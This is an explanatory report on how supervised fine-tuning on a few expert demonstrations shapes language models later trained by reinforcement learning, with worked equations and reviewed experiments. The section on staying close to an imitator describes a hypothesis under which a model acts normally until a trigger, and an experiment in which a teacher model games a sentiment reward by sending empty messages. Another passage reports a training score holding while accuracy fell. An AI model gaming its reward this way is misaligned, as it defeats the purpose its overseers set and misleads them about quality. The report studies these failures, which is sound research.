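# How Small Sets of Expert Demonstrations Shape Models Later Trained by Reinforcement Learning

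## Training on demonstrations, then on rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

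Developers then usually train the model in two further ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to reproduce demonstrations, which are inputs paired with an expert's responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the demonstrations are few and all come from one person, how much of that person's way of writing and making decisions remains after RL, and does it appear in responses to inputs the person never saw?

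### Imitating the expert

SFT works one token at a time. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the expert's response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses, with weights $\theta$. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, then has the form that Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, give it:

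$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term is the log probability that the model assigns to the expert's next token, given the input and the expert's earlier tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model hardest toward expert tokens to which it assigns a low probability.

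Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pretraining uses the same loss. SFT differs mainly in the data and in leaving the input's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict what users ask. The steps are also smaller, typically by a factor of ten to a hundred. Every token of the response counts equally in the sum, which matters a good deal for copying one person. A comma adds a term just as the word that settles a verdict does, and most responses contain many more tokens like the comma.

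Changing all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory. Training an adapter, a small set of added weights, takes less and leaves the original weights fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 16 have 131,072 in total, or 0.8% as many. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports a rule of thumb that full SFT needs about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory per billion weights, while adapter methods can often reduce the total to between 5 and 20 gigabytes. Even with an adapter, RL needs more memory than SFT because the model must also generate text throughout training. Adapters are attractive for modeling individual people because each one is a small separate file,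 and many people's adapters can share one base model.

### Learning from a score

RL runs as a loop. The model samples a response to an input, a scorer gives the response a number (the reward), and an update shifts the weights so that high-reward responses become more probable. The updated model then samples again. The scorer may be a program that checks an answer, a human, or a reward model, which is a model that stands in for a human scorer. RL requires a way to tell better responses from worse ones, but nobody has to write a correct response.

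Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of responses to the same input and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. In an example from Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), four attempts at a maths question earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. A clip limits how much one batch can change the policy, and a KL penalty, which penalises moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the starting policy, restrains drift over the whole run. *DeepSeekMath*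 began from a model that had already gone through SFT, sampled 64 responses per question, and raised the model's score on a competition maths benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### An editor's fifty paragraphs

A magazine editor might supply 50 draft paragraphs, each with a corrected version. The draft is the input and the correction is the demonstrated response. SFT makes the model more likely to produce those 50 corrections. If it works, the model will also edit a new draft as the editor would, using short sentences and avoiding opening adverbs.

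For RL, the developer collects 500 new drafts that nobody has corrected. The model writes eight versions of each, and a reward model scores them because no editor will read 4,000 paragraphs for a single pass. The original 50 corrections are no longer used in training unless the developer deliberately keeps them in. Otherwise, they influence the model only through the starting policy, which is the model SFT produced, and through whatever the developer used from them to build the reward model. If the reward model rewards clarity in general, only the starting policy reflects anything specific to this editor.

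The editor has two things to pass on, style and judgement. Style is how a person expresses things, including wording, rhythm, structure and tone. Judgement is which option, answer or evaluation the person would choose, however it is worded. Our editor's preference for "use" over "utilise" is a matter of style. The same editor shows judgement by cutting a charming anecdote because it weakens the argument, and by leaving a clumsy sentence alone because it is a quotation. A model could learn one without the other. It could imitate the editor's sentences perfectly but keep all the anecdotes the editor would cut, or it could make exactly the editor's cuts and fill the gaps with purple prose. A reader who compares the prose will notice the purple prose but may well miss the bad anecdotes.

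Verma saw something close to the first failure after fine-tuning a model on thousands of traces in which an expert searched the web, found the results inadequate, searched again and only then answered. The model's output looked just like the traces, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma concludes that SFT teaches form and RL teaches judgement.

That distinction is helpful, but it is one practitioner's account and uses "judgement" more narrowly than the editor's case requires. A program can check whether a search agent found the right fact, but not whether this editor would have kept the anecdote, and a reward for good editing in general could train the model towards some other editor's decisions. Even where a program can check the answer, the reward may not track what it is meant to measure. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held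 at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

*LIMA*, a 2023 paper that trained a model on 1,000 demonstrations, proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format for using it. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but thinks the paper draws the wrong lesson. RL on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. On either view, 50 paragraphs could plausibly shift the model's prose, but neither view gives much reason to be confident that they would shift its decisions.

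### Why SFT usually comes first

RL can reinforce only what the model already produces at least occasionally. Suppose one response in a thousand is good enough to earn any reward. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses will then contain a success. In the other groups, every response scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If three responses in ten succeed, about 94% of groups contain both successes and failures, so almost every input provides a training signal. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems beyond a model's ability and lists expert demonstrations among the remedies.

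In practice, the obstacle is often the format of the model's output. Verma's first run earned zero reward for 156 steps because the search agent's queries were so malformed that every attempt failed the format check. A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed traces got some attempts through, with no change to the reward. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses SFT for a similar purpose. The base model did not reliably put its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags, so the scoring software could not tell them apart. A short SFT stage meant to prepare a model for RL is called a cold start, and it does not have to teach the model anything about an expert's taste.

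Starting with demonstrations is also more efficient, because each token of a demonstration supplies a training signal, while RL has to generate a whole response before it gets one number. Jiang and colleagues describe SFT followed by RL as common practice wherever developers can train a reliable reward model. But a model that already writes varied, well-formed attempts at the task, some good and some bad, can go straight to RL.

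The two stages also differ in whose text the model trains on. SFT is off-policy, meaning the responses come from someone else. During training, the model always predicts the next token after a stretch of the expert's writing, but in use it has to continue its own writing, which may already contain a mistake the expert would never have made. Jiang and colleagues note that such errors can compound. RL is on-policy, meaning the model trains on responses it has just sampled itself, including any mistakes in them.

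Two recent studies cast doubt on another advantage that many researchers have credited to on-policy training, that the model forgets less of what it could do before. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT runs that taught a model to call software tools. Smaller steps and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points on a set of older abilities, so much of the forgetting came from the settings. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied only whether a small model trained on its own responses or those of a larger teacher model. The best average accuracies were 72% with its own responses and 73% with the teacher's, and forgetting again varied with the size of the steps.

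The teacher in that study was a model and the tasks were reasoning problems, so the result applies only loosely to a human editor. Still, under one of the two training objectives tested, the small model picked up less of the teacher's style by accident when it practiced on its own responses. That is a benefit for someone who wants only correct answers, but not for someone who is paying for the editor's voice.

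### Three distances of generalisation

A model that reproduces the 50 corrections may only have memorised them. To test whether it learned more than that, the developer needs held-out inputs, which are inputs kept out of training. These can be more or less similar to the demonstrations.

- **New inputs of the same kind.** The editor corrected paragraphs from gardening columns, and the model gets another gardening column.
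- **New topics.** The task is still to correct a paragraph, but the paragraph is about monetary policy.
- **New tasks or formats.** The model has to write a column from nothing, say which of two submissions the editor would print, or explain to the writer what is wrong.

A model that does well on tasks like its demonstrations can still do very badly on slightly different ones. Lambert reports an experiment in which models followed written directions through city streets. Training used absolute directions such as north and east, and the test switched to left and right. Before the extra training, the model got 80.8% of individual steps right under the changed format. After SFT it got 1.3%, and after RL 91.8%. The streets and landmarks were of the same sort as in training, but changing how the model had to phrase its moves was enough to make the SFT version fail. The 1.3% may not be a fixed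 property of SFT, given what Joshi and colleagues found about settings.

Piskorz and colleagues found that training the small model on its own responses helped it with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but the advantage did not reliably last after a further round of RL.

### What counts as a small set

In this report, a small set means anything from fewer than ten demonstrations to a few thousand. Verma estimates that a useful warm start takes a few hundred to a few thousand good traces. Developers often use far more. *DeepSeekMath* used 776,000 examples for SFT on mathematics alone, and Lambert suggests around a million prompts as the basis for a capable general model.

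The number of demonstrations alone is a poor measure of how much training they provide. Fifty 100-word paragraphs by the editor contain 5,000 words, while fifty 3,000-word reports contain 150,000, thirty times as much text to train on. The training settings also matter. Two passes over 50 examples update the weights four times in batches of 32, but a hundred times if the model trains on one example at a time.

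Variety probably matters more than either for judgement. If all 50 corrections shorten the draft, they fit "always cut" as well as they fit the editor's real rule, and no amount of training on them will show which rule is right. One example in which the editor adds a sentence would be more useful than ten more cuts.

Direct evidence on the editor's case is scarce. In the studies that Jiang and colleagues surveyed, the share combining SFT with RL rose from 20.0% in 2023 to 70.6% in 2025, while the share of data that people had curated or scraped from the web fell from 6.7% to 2.8%. Their survey covers question answering, mathematics, software agents and code, so it leaves out most work on writing. Even so, researchers who run both stages mostly use demonstrations from other models or from many people pooled together, and those who study a single person mostly stop before RL. No published study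 appears to follow one human expert's small set of demonstrations through SFT and RL and then test the result on new inputs, so the evidence has to come from studies of the separate steps.

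## What theory predicts about copying an expert before optimising a reward

Separate bodies of theory cover copying an expert and optimising a reward. Research on imitation learning, which has mostly dealt with robots and games, covers training a policy from demonstrations alone. The mathematics of RL with a KL penalty describes how optimising a reward then changes that policy.

### Mistakes that compound

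A model in use continues its own text rather than the expert's, so its errors can compound. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in self-driving cars, where each mistake changes the inputs to the next decision and the policy has never learned to recover.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert a policy that copies it can perform. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's at any one step, in situations the expert reaches, and let T be the number of steps. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the probability of a mistake by step t is at most about tε, and in the worst case a policy that has made one mistake gets every later step wrong.

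*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner attempts the task, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected. After enough rounds, the learner has trained on the situations its own mistakes lead to. The extra cost is then of order uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the only cost is the wrong action itself, u is at most 1.

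With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the first bound gives 10 expected mistakes and the second gives 0.1. For one sequence-prediction problem, an exact formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives 4.7, about half the first bound.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε means different things in the two bounds. In the first it is the error rate on the expert's text, and in the second it is the error rate on the learner's own text, mistakes included, which is harder to keep at 0.001. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of rounds that grows with T. If one wrong action can ruin everything after it, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. To use DAgger, our editor would have to read the model's half-finished edits in each round and say what should come next, which is feedback that fifty finished paragraphs cannot provide.

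Fortunately, the gap may be smaller than these bounds suggest. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed copying with the log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. Earlier analyses counted wrong actions step by step. The log loss fits the probability of the whole sequence, so the analysis can ask whether the copy and the expert part ways anywhere in it, and count that once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

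$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent and n is the number of demonstrations. T does not appear. If a response gets a single score, its length makes no difference. If every token can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, as it does with DAgger.

The result requires that the model can represent the expert's policy, that the same weights are used at every step, as in a language model, and that the expert is deterministic, always responding to the same input in the same way. Under these conditions, querying the expert brings no general improvement. Human editors are not deterministic. For an expert who varies, the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If such an expert is combined with a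 reward for every token, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case again grows with T².

These results guarantee little from 50 paragraphs. With R = 1, δ = 0.05 and only a million candidate policies, which is very few for a neural network, the bound on the shortfall is 2.8, even though the shortfall cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take 1,400 demonstrations. A pretrained model may do far better, because pretraining has already made some policies much more likely than others, but the theorem does not account for that.

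Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where longer tasks did not widen the performance gap between the expert and the model copying it. The gap did widen on a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex expert policy. Editing prose seems more like the bracket task than the other two.

### What the KL penalty preserves

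Suppose SFT has produced a decent copy and RL begins. For one input, write π₀(y) for the starting policy's probability of response y, r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the KL penalty. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this in the usual way, by adding a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative for each response to zero:

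$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solve for π(y), gather everything that is the same for all responses into a constant Z, and the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In this example, a paragraph has three possible edits, with starting probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, so the products are 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546. Dividing each product by their total, 2.111, gives the final probabilities. The table also covers a stronger and a weaker penalty.

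| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After RL, β = 2 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 |
| After RL, β = 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 |
| After RL, β = 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 |

At β = 0.5, the best edit is 26 times as likely as it was at the start, but the worst edit is still the most common. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect.

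The ratio of two responses' probabilities is more useful than either probability for predicting which of an expert's habits will survive RL. Z cancels in the ratio, so RL changes the odds only by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). For example, SFT might make a version with "use" four times as likely as the same version with "utilise". If both earn the same reward, the first will still be four times as likely after RL. If "utilise" earns an extra 0.7, the two come out about even at β = 0.5. So habits that don't affect the reward should survive, and those that lower it should fade. A reward for good editing will usually depend more on what the editor cuts than on the choice between "use" and "utilise", so RL will probably change judgement more than style.

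Under the formula, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because zero times any finite multiplier is zero. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so in practice the problem is with very rare responses.

Real training may not reach this optimum. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the model's weights can't represent the ideal distribution, a small β pushes training towards a handful of acceptable responses instead. A large β can hurt performance on some tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several values of β on a small model. On the PantryPlan task, β = 0.3 kept a measure of diversity at 0.93, close to the starting policy's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the model solved only 20.7% within eight attempts at the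 same β, compared with 81.6% for a method that replayed earlier successes.

### When RL has nothing to learn from

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail. If each of K independent attempts at a prompt succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. With eight attempts, the model gets at least one success on about 8% of prompts when the success rate is 1%, and on about 83% when it is 20%. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the expected signal shrinks in proportion to p as successes become rare. *DRIFT* (2026) puts the comfortable range at success rates from 0.2 to 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups contain both successes and failures.

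A single success in a group gives GRPO a poor training signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the strength of the update for k successes in a group of G as √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four. This loss of strength is modest. The bigger problem, which *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyses, is that the model has only one successful response to learn from. If the only good edit in the group happens to open with an adverb, GRPO makes the adverb more likely along with everything else in the edit. With four good edits, such accidental features may average out.

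Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the role of the starting probability by rewarding models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that began at about 3.5% learned it after 40 steps without progress. A smaller one that began at about 0.5% never did. Size could explain some of that difference, but they also used SFT to raise or lower the quotation's probability before RL. Raising it led to quick success, and pushing it close to zero led to failure. (Experiments with the arithmetic game Countdown, in the next section, make a similar test with habits of reasoning.)

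They also found that RL could teach behaviour the starting policy almost never produced if the reward gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, because each small improvement was within the model's reach. A reward model that grades edits from 1 to 10 gives this kind of partial credit, but only for improvement in whatever it measures.

Theorists call the general requirement coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by how often a target policy, such as an expert, gives a response that the model is at least N times less likely to give. A low share of such responses is necessary and sufficient for success when the model writes about N responses and a scorer picks the best. The connection to RL is less well understood, though it fits a pattern that *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes, in which models trained with RL beat their base models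 when each gets a few attempts, but the base models often catch up when each gets many.

A model can have a low SFT loss and still have poor coverage. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues saw the model's average fit to the data improve throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best starting point for RL.

### How copying can remove what RL needs

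A small set of demonstrations is likely to miss some of the expert's rarer choices. If our editor lengthens one paragraph in fifty, the chance that 50 demonstrations include no lengthened paragraph is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In that case, a copy that matches the observed frequencies will never lengthen a paragraph, so reinforcement learning will have no lengthened paragraph to reward.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, proved that confining a policy to the demonstrated actions can block RL altogether. They constructed tasks where, given fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that every such policy falls short of the demonstrator by more than ε. For 50 demonstrations, that shortfall is only 0.001, but an action the demonstrator rarely takes may be the one RL should make common. In these tasks, no amount of practice with the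 cloned policy is enough to find a near-optimal one.

Adding random actions restores coverage, but it also spoils decisions that the demonstrations had settled. If the noise is weak enough to do little damage, the model tries the missing action too rarely. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* instead spreads probability only where the demonstrations leave doubt. In the simplest version, if the expert took an action c times out of m in a situation with A available actions, that action gets probability (c + 1)/(m + A).

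If an editor has four options for a certain kind of sentence and has cut it all three times it came up, plain copying gives cutting a probability of 100%. The alternative gives cutting 4/7, or 57%, and each of the other three options 14%. After 300 cuts in 300 cases, the alternative gives cutting 99% and the others about 0.3% each. The final policy mixes a small share of the alternative's distribution into the plain copy, and its guaranteed performance before RL is as good as the plain copy's, up to a constant factor.

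Robots rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, so instead of counting how often each one occurs, the practical version trains many predictors on resampled copies of the demonstrations. It measures how much they disagree and adds that much noise to the demonstrated actions before training the policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues gave a robot arm ten human demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then let it practise 100 times and learn to choose the best of several sampled actions. With plain copying, it improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and with the added noise, from 7 to 13. Twenty trials is very few, but results were similar across 16 simulated tasks. Both methods began at a little over 20% success there, and after 2,000 practice runs plain copying reached 36.3% and the noisy version 63.4%.

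The paper leaves open whether the method would help language models. Pretraining gives a language model plenty of examples of people lengthening paragraphs, so 50 corrections would more likely make lengthening rare than impossible. The method also has a drawback when the aim is to copy one person. The demonstrations don't rule out the extra options, but some are things this editor would never do, and RL then selects among them all by reward.

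### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this kind of open-mindedness can be dangerous. A KL penalty measures distance from the copy rather than from the expert, so it may not keep the final model trustworthy even if the expert is. Suppose the editor never insults a writer, but the copy does so once in a thousand edits. If the final policy matches the copy, its divergence from the copy is zero and its divergence from the editor is infinite.

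One insult in a thousand might be tolerable, but RL can make insults much more common. The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the expert and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For example, one hypothesis is that the editor works normally until the first column on monetary policy, then does whatever scores highest. Until that column arrives, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so earlier data can't reduce its weight relative to the ordinary one. It starts with less weight only because its program is slightly longer. RL can therefore switch to the high-scoring behaviour with a one-off KL penalty that depends on the extra length, however careful the real editor is.

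To test whether something like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a copy of the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, while an unchanged copy played the student. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, according to a sentiment classifier. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence over a conversation to 10 or 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, and continuing this way added little KL divergence. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations as better 88.7% of the time with the 20-nat limit and 84.7% of the time with the 10-nat limit.

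A total KL divergence of ten nats is enough for a single switch to behaviour with a starting probability of about 1 in 22,000. Under the same limit, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones, even though their average divergence per token was lower. A small KL divergence per token may therefore occur alongside a large change in behaviour.

How much of this applies to the editor's model depends on several assumptions. The theorem proves that a high-scoring policy with a small KL penalty exists, but not that training will find it. Nobody can compute the ideal imitator, and SFT resembles it only loosely. In the experiment, a simple behaviour, silence, did take over, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its simplicity did not come from its high reward, so the claimed link between high reward and simplicity remains untested. The experiment also used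 Mixtral, a general text predictor, rather than a copy of one trusted expert.

The argument also assumes that very high reward is bad. If the scorer measured exactly what the editor wanted, maximising its score would be fine. The assumption is more plausible with a learned reward model, whose scores can keep rising while quality falls, as a later section describes. The argument also requires a new situation, which is easy to find when the demonstration set is small, because almost everything is new after 50 gardening paragraphs.

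Even so, the KL limit gives some protection. With a total limit of 10 nats, training cannot make a behaviour certain if its starting probability is below 1 in 22,000. The remaining risk comes from behaviours that the expert would never choose but the copy still might.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the expert would give it. It assigns the remaining probability to asking the expert for help. Wagenmaker and colleagues do nearly the opposite. If the editor has made a cut in all three cases seen so far, their method still gives the other options some probability because the editor might sometimes choose them, whereas the pessimistic imitator withholds it because the editor might never do so. This protects the editor better but leaves RL fewer options to explore. The pessimistic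 imitator had no practical implementation when it was proposed, and like DAgger, it needs an expert who remains available.

### An expert who knows more than the model

So far we have assumed that the model and the expert see the same input. In practice, our editor may cut an anecdote because the magazine ran the same story in March, or keep one because the writer phoned to plead for it, and neither fact is in the draft.

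Suppose that, among drafts the model cannot tell apart, the editor cuts the anecdote in 70% and keeps it in 30%, always for a good reason. A model that perfectly copies these frequencies cuts at random 70% of the time and agrees with the editor in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. More demonstrations would make the estimate of the 70% more precise, but a policy that sees only the draft can agree with the editor at most 70% of the time, by always cutting.

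With a reward of 1 for each decision that matches the editor's and β = 0.5, the formula predicts that RL will raise the model's rate of cutting from 70% to 84%, and its agreement with the editor from 58% to 64%. Agreement improves because the model makes fewer exceptions, which in this example are where the editor's judgement departs from a simple rule.

When the model cannot represent the expert's policy, errors can again compound as responses get longer. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case and mentions hidden information as one possible cause of the mismatch. If the best available policy is at a squared distance of 0.001 from the expert, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, SFT on 100-token responses can produce a policy at a squared distance of the order of 0.1. Any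 training loss that adds up errors token by token has this weakness in the worst case.

Some demonstrations may teach the wrong lesson. If the editor changes "2019" to "2021" after calling the author, SFT raises the probability of a date that nothing in the draft supports. The model can't call the author, so it can learn from the example to change dates without evidence. To avoid that, the developer has to add the author's answer to the input or leave the correction out.

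## Controlled experiments on how demonstrations shape later reinforcement learning

If RL can only reward behaviour that a model already shows sometimes, changing the behaviour in the demonstrations should change what RL achieves. To test this, researchers train copies of one model on different demonstrations, then train every copy with the same RL. Most of these experiments have used puzzles and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

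### Habits of reasoning in a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models given identical RL training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, each with about three billion weights. A correct answer earned 1 point and correct formatting earned 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

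Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the difference came from four habits: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before RL, and its accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more frequent. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't show that the habits caused the difference.

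Gandhi and colleagues next used demonstrations to teach Llama the habits. For each of five sets, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 1,200 Countdown games under instructions to use certain habits and no others, and 1,000 of its solutions became demonstrations. One set contained only backtracking, three paired backtracking with one of the other habits, and one contained all four. Two more sets served as controls, one with empty reasoning and one with meaningless filler as long as the reasoning in the four-habit set. Each model was trained on its set five times and then went through the same RL as before.

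After training on a thousand demonstrations that contained the habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. With either control, it finished at about 30 to 35%, roughly the same as without any demonstrations, so longer responses alone did not help. A thousand empty demonstrations made Qwen worse, and it stopped using the habits it had started with.

Another set contained all four habits but only wrong solutions. Llama did as well after training on it as after training on the set with correct solutions. The demonstrations only had to get the model to search, because the reward identified correct answers. This is much less encouraging for our editor, because the model can learn what this editor considers a good cut only from the demonstrations if the reward can't measure it. Bad demonstrations would then teach the model the wrong standards.

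When the demonstrations contained all four habits, RL strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. But each of the last two survived when the demonstrations paired it with backtracking alone. So a habit's survival depended on the other habits in the set as well as on its own usefulness. Perhaps the habits competed, and RL weakened the less useful ones only when better ones were available. The KL penalty was very small (a coefficient of 0.001), so it can have done little to preserve any of them.

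Even a behavior that persists through RL may change form. Early in RL, Qwen wrote out its checks in remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped the remarks and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

All five habit sets include backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification or subgoals alone would have been enough, or whether Llama needed demonstrations of Countdown in particular. To test the latter, Gandhi and colleagues collected mathematical web pages rich or poor in the four habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of either the habit-rich or the habit-poor text. After RL on Countdown, the version trained on habit-rich text did about as well as Qwen, while the version trained on habit-poor text improved little. The habits therefore carried over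 from ordinary mathematics to a number game, though this took far more text than 1,000 short solutions.

### How many mistakes to demonstrate

Every successful set included backtracking. To study how much of it to show, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, built demonstrations with a fixed number of backtracks. For Countdown and Sudoku, a search program found a solution and then inserted wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound step. For Arc 1D, where the solver must infer the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, a program tried hand-written rules. The table gives the percentage of problems that a three-billion-weight Qwen model solved after RL.

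| Demonstrations before RL | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| No backtracks | 90.1 | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| One backtrack | 86.9 | 69.7 | 0.0 |
| Two (Sudoku: five) | 86.1 | 60.8 | 28.9 |
| Three (Sudoku: ten) | 84.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

In Countdown, the model did worse with flawless demonstrations than with none, while demonstrations with one backtrack (a mistake followed by a recovery) added more than 20 points. The runs allowed responses of different lengths, so comparisons with the top row are rough. Response length doesn't explain the pattern, since responses averaged 796 tokens with one backtrack and 745 with three. In Arc 1D, where the solver has only a small pool of rules to try, flawless demonstrations worked best.

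Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking. The Countdown result is solid, because one backtrack was also best for a larger Qwen model, a Llama model and the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which solved 47.6% with one and 35.2% with none. The Sudoku result is less reliable, because the model scored 28.9% with five backtracks and zero with one or ten, which may reflect unstable training. Three tasks are also limited evidence for a rule about difficulty.

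They also tested wrong demonstrations, this time using a model's own failed attempts. On all but one of the tasks, failed attempts changed performance after RL in the same direction as successful ones. They then shuffled the responses in their best backtracking demonstrations so that each was paired with the wrong question. The format and the number of backtracks stayed the same, but RL made almost no progress, and on Countdown and Arc 1D the reward stalled after 60 to 80 updates. So a demonstration can reach the wrong answer and still be useful, as long as it responds to its own question, but accidentally mismatching questions and responses could ruin a run.

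### Memorising the instructions

Those experiments tested models on new problems under the old rules, whereas Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules between training and testing in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In their card game, General Points, the player makes 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The same paper includes the street-directions experiment that Lambert reports, in which accuracy under the changed format collapsed after SFT but rose after RL. The researchers found the same contrast in versions that used images.

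Even so, their RL began from a model already trained with SFT. *Primitives and Paths* summarises their position as being that SFT is useful for establishing the output format and some initial behaviour, and that RL then generalises more strongly. On this view, demonstrations play a large role in getting RL started but a small one in what the model finally learns.

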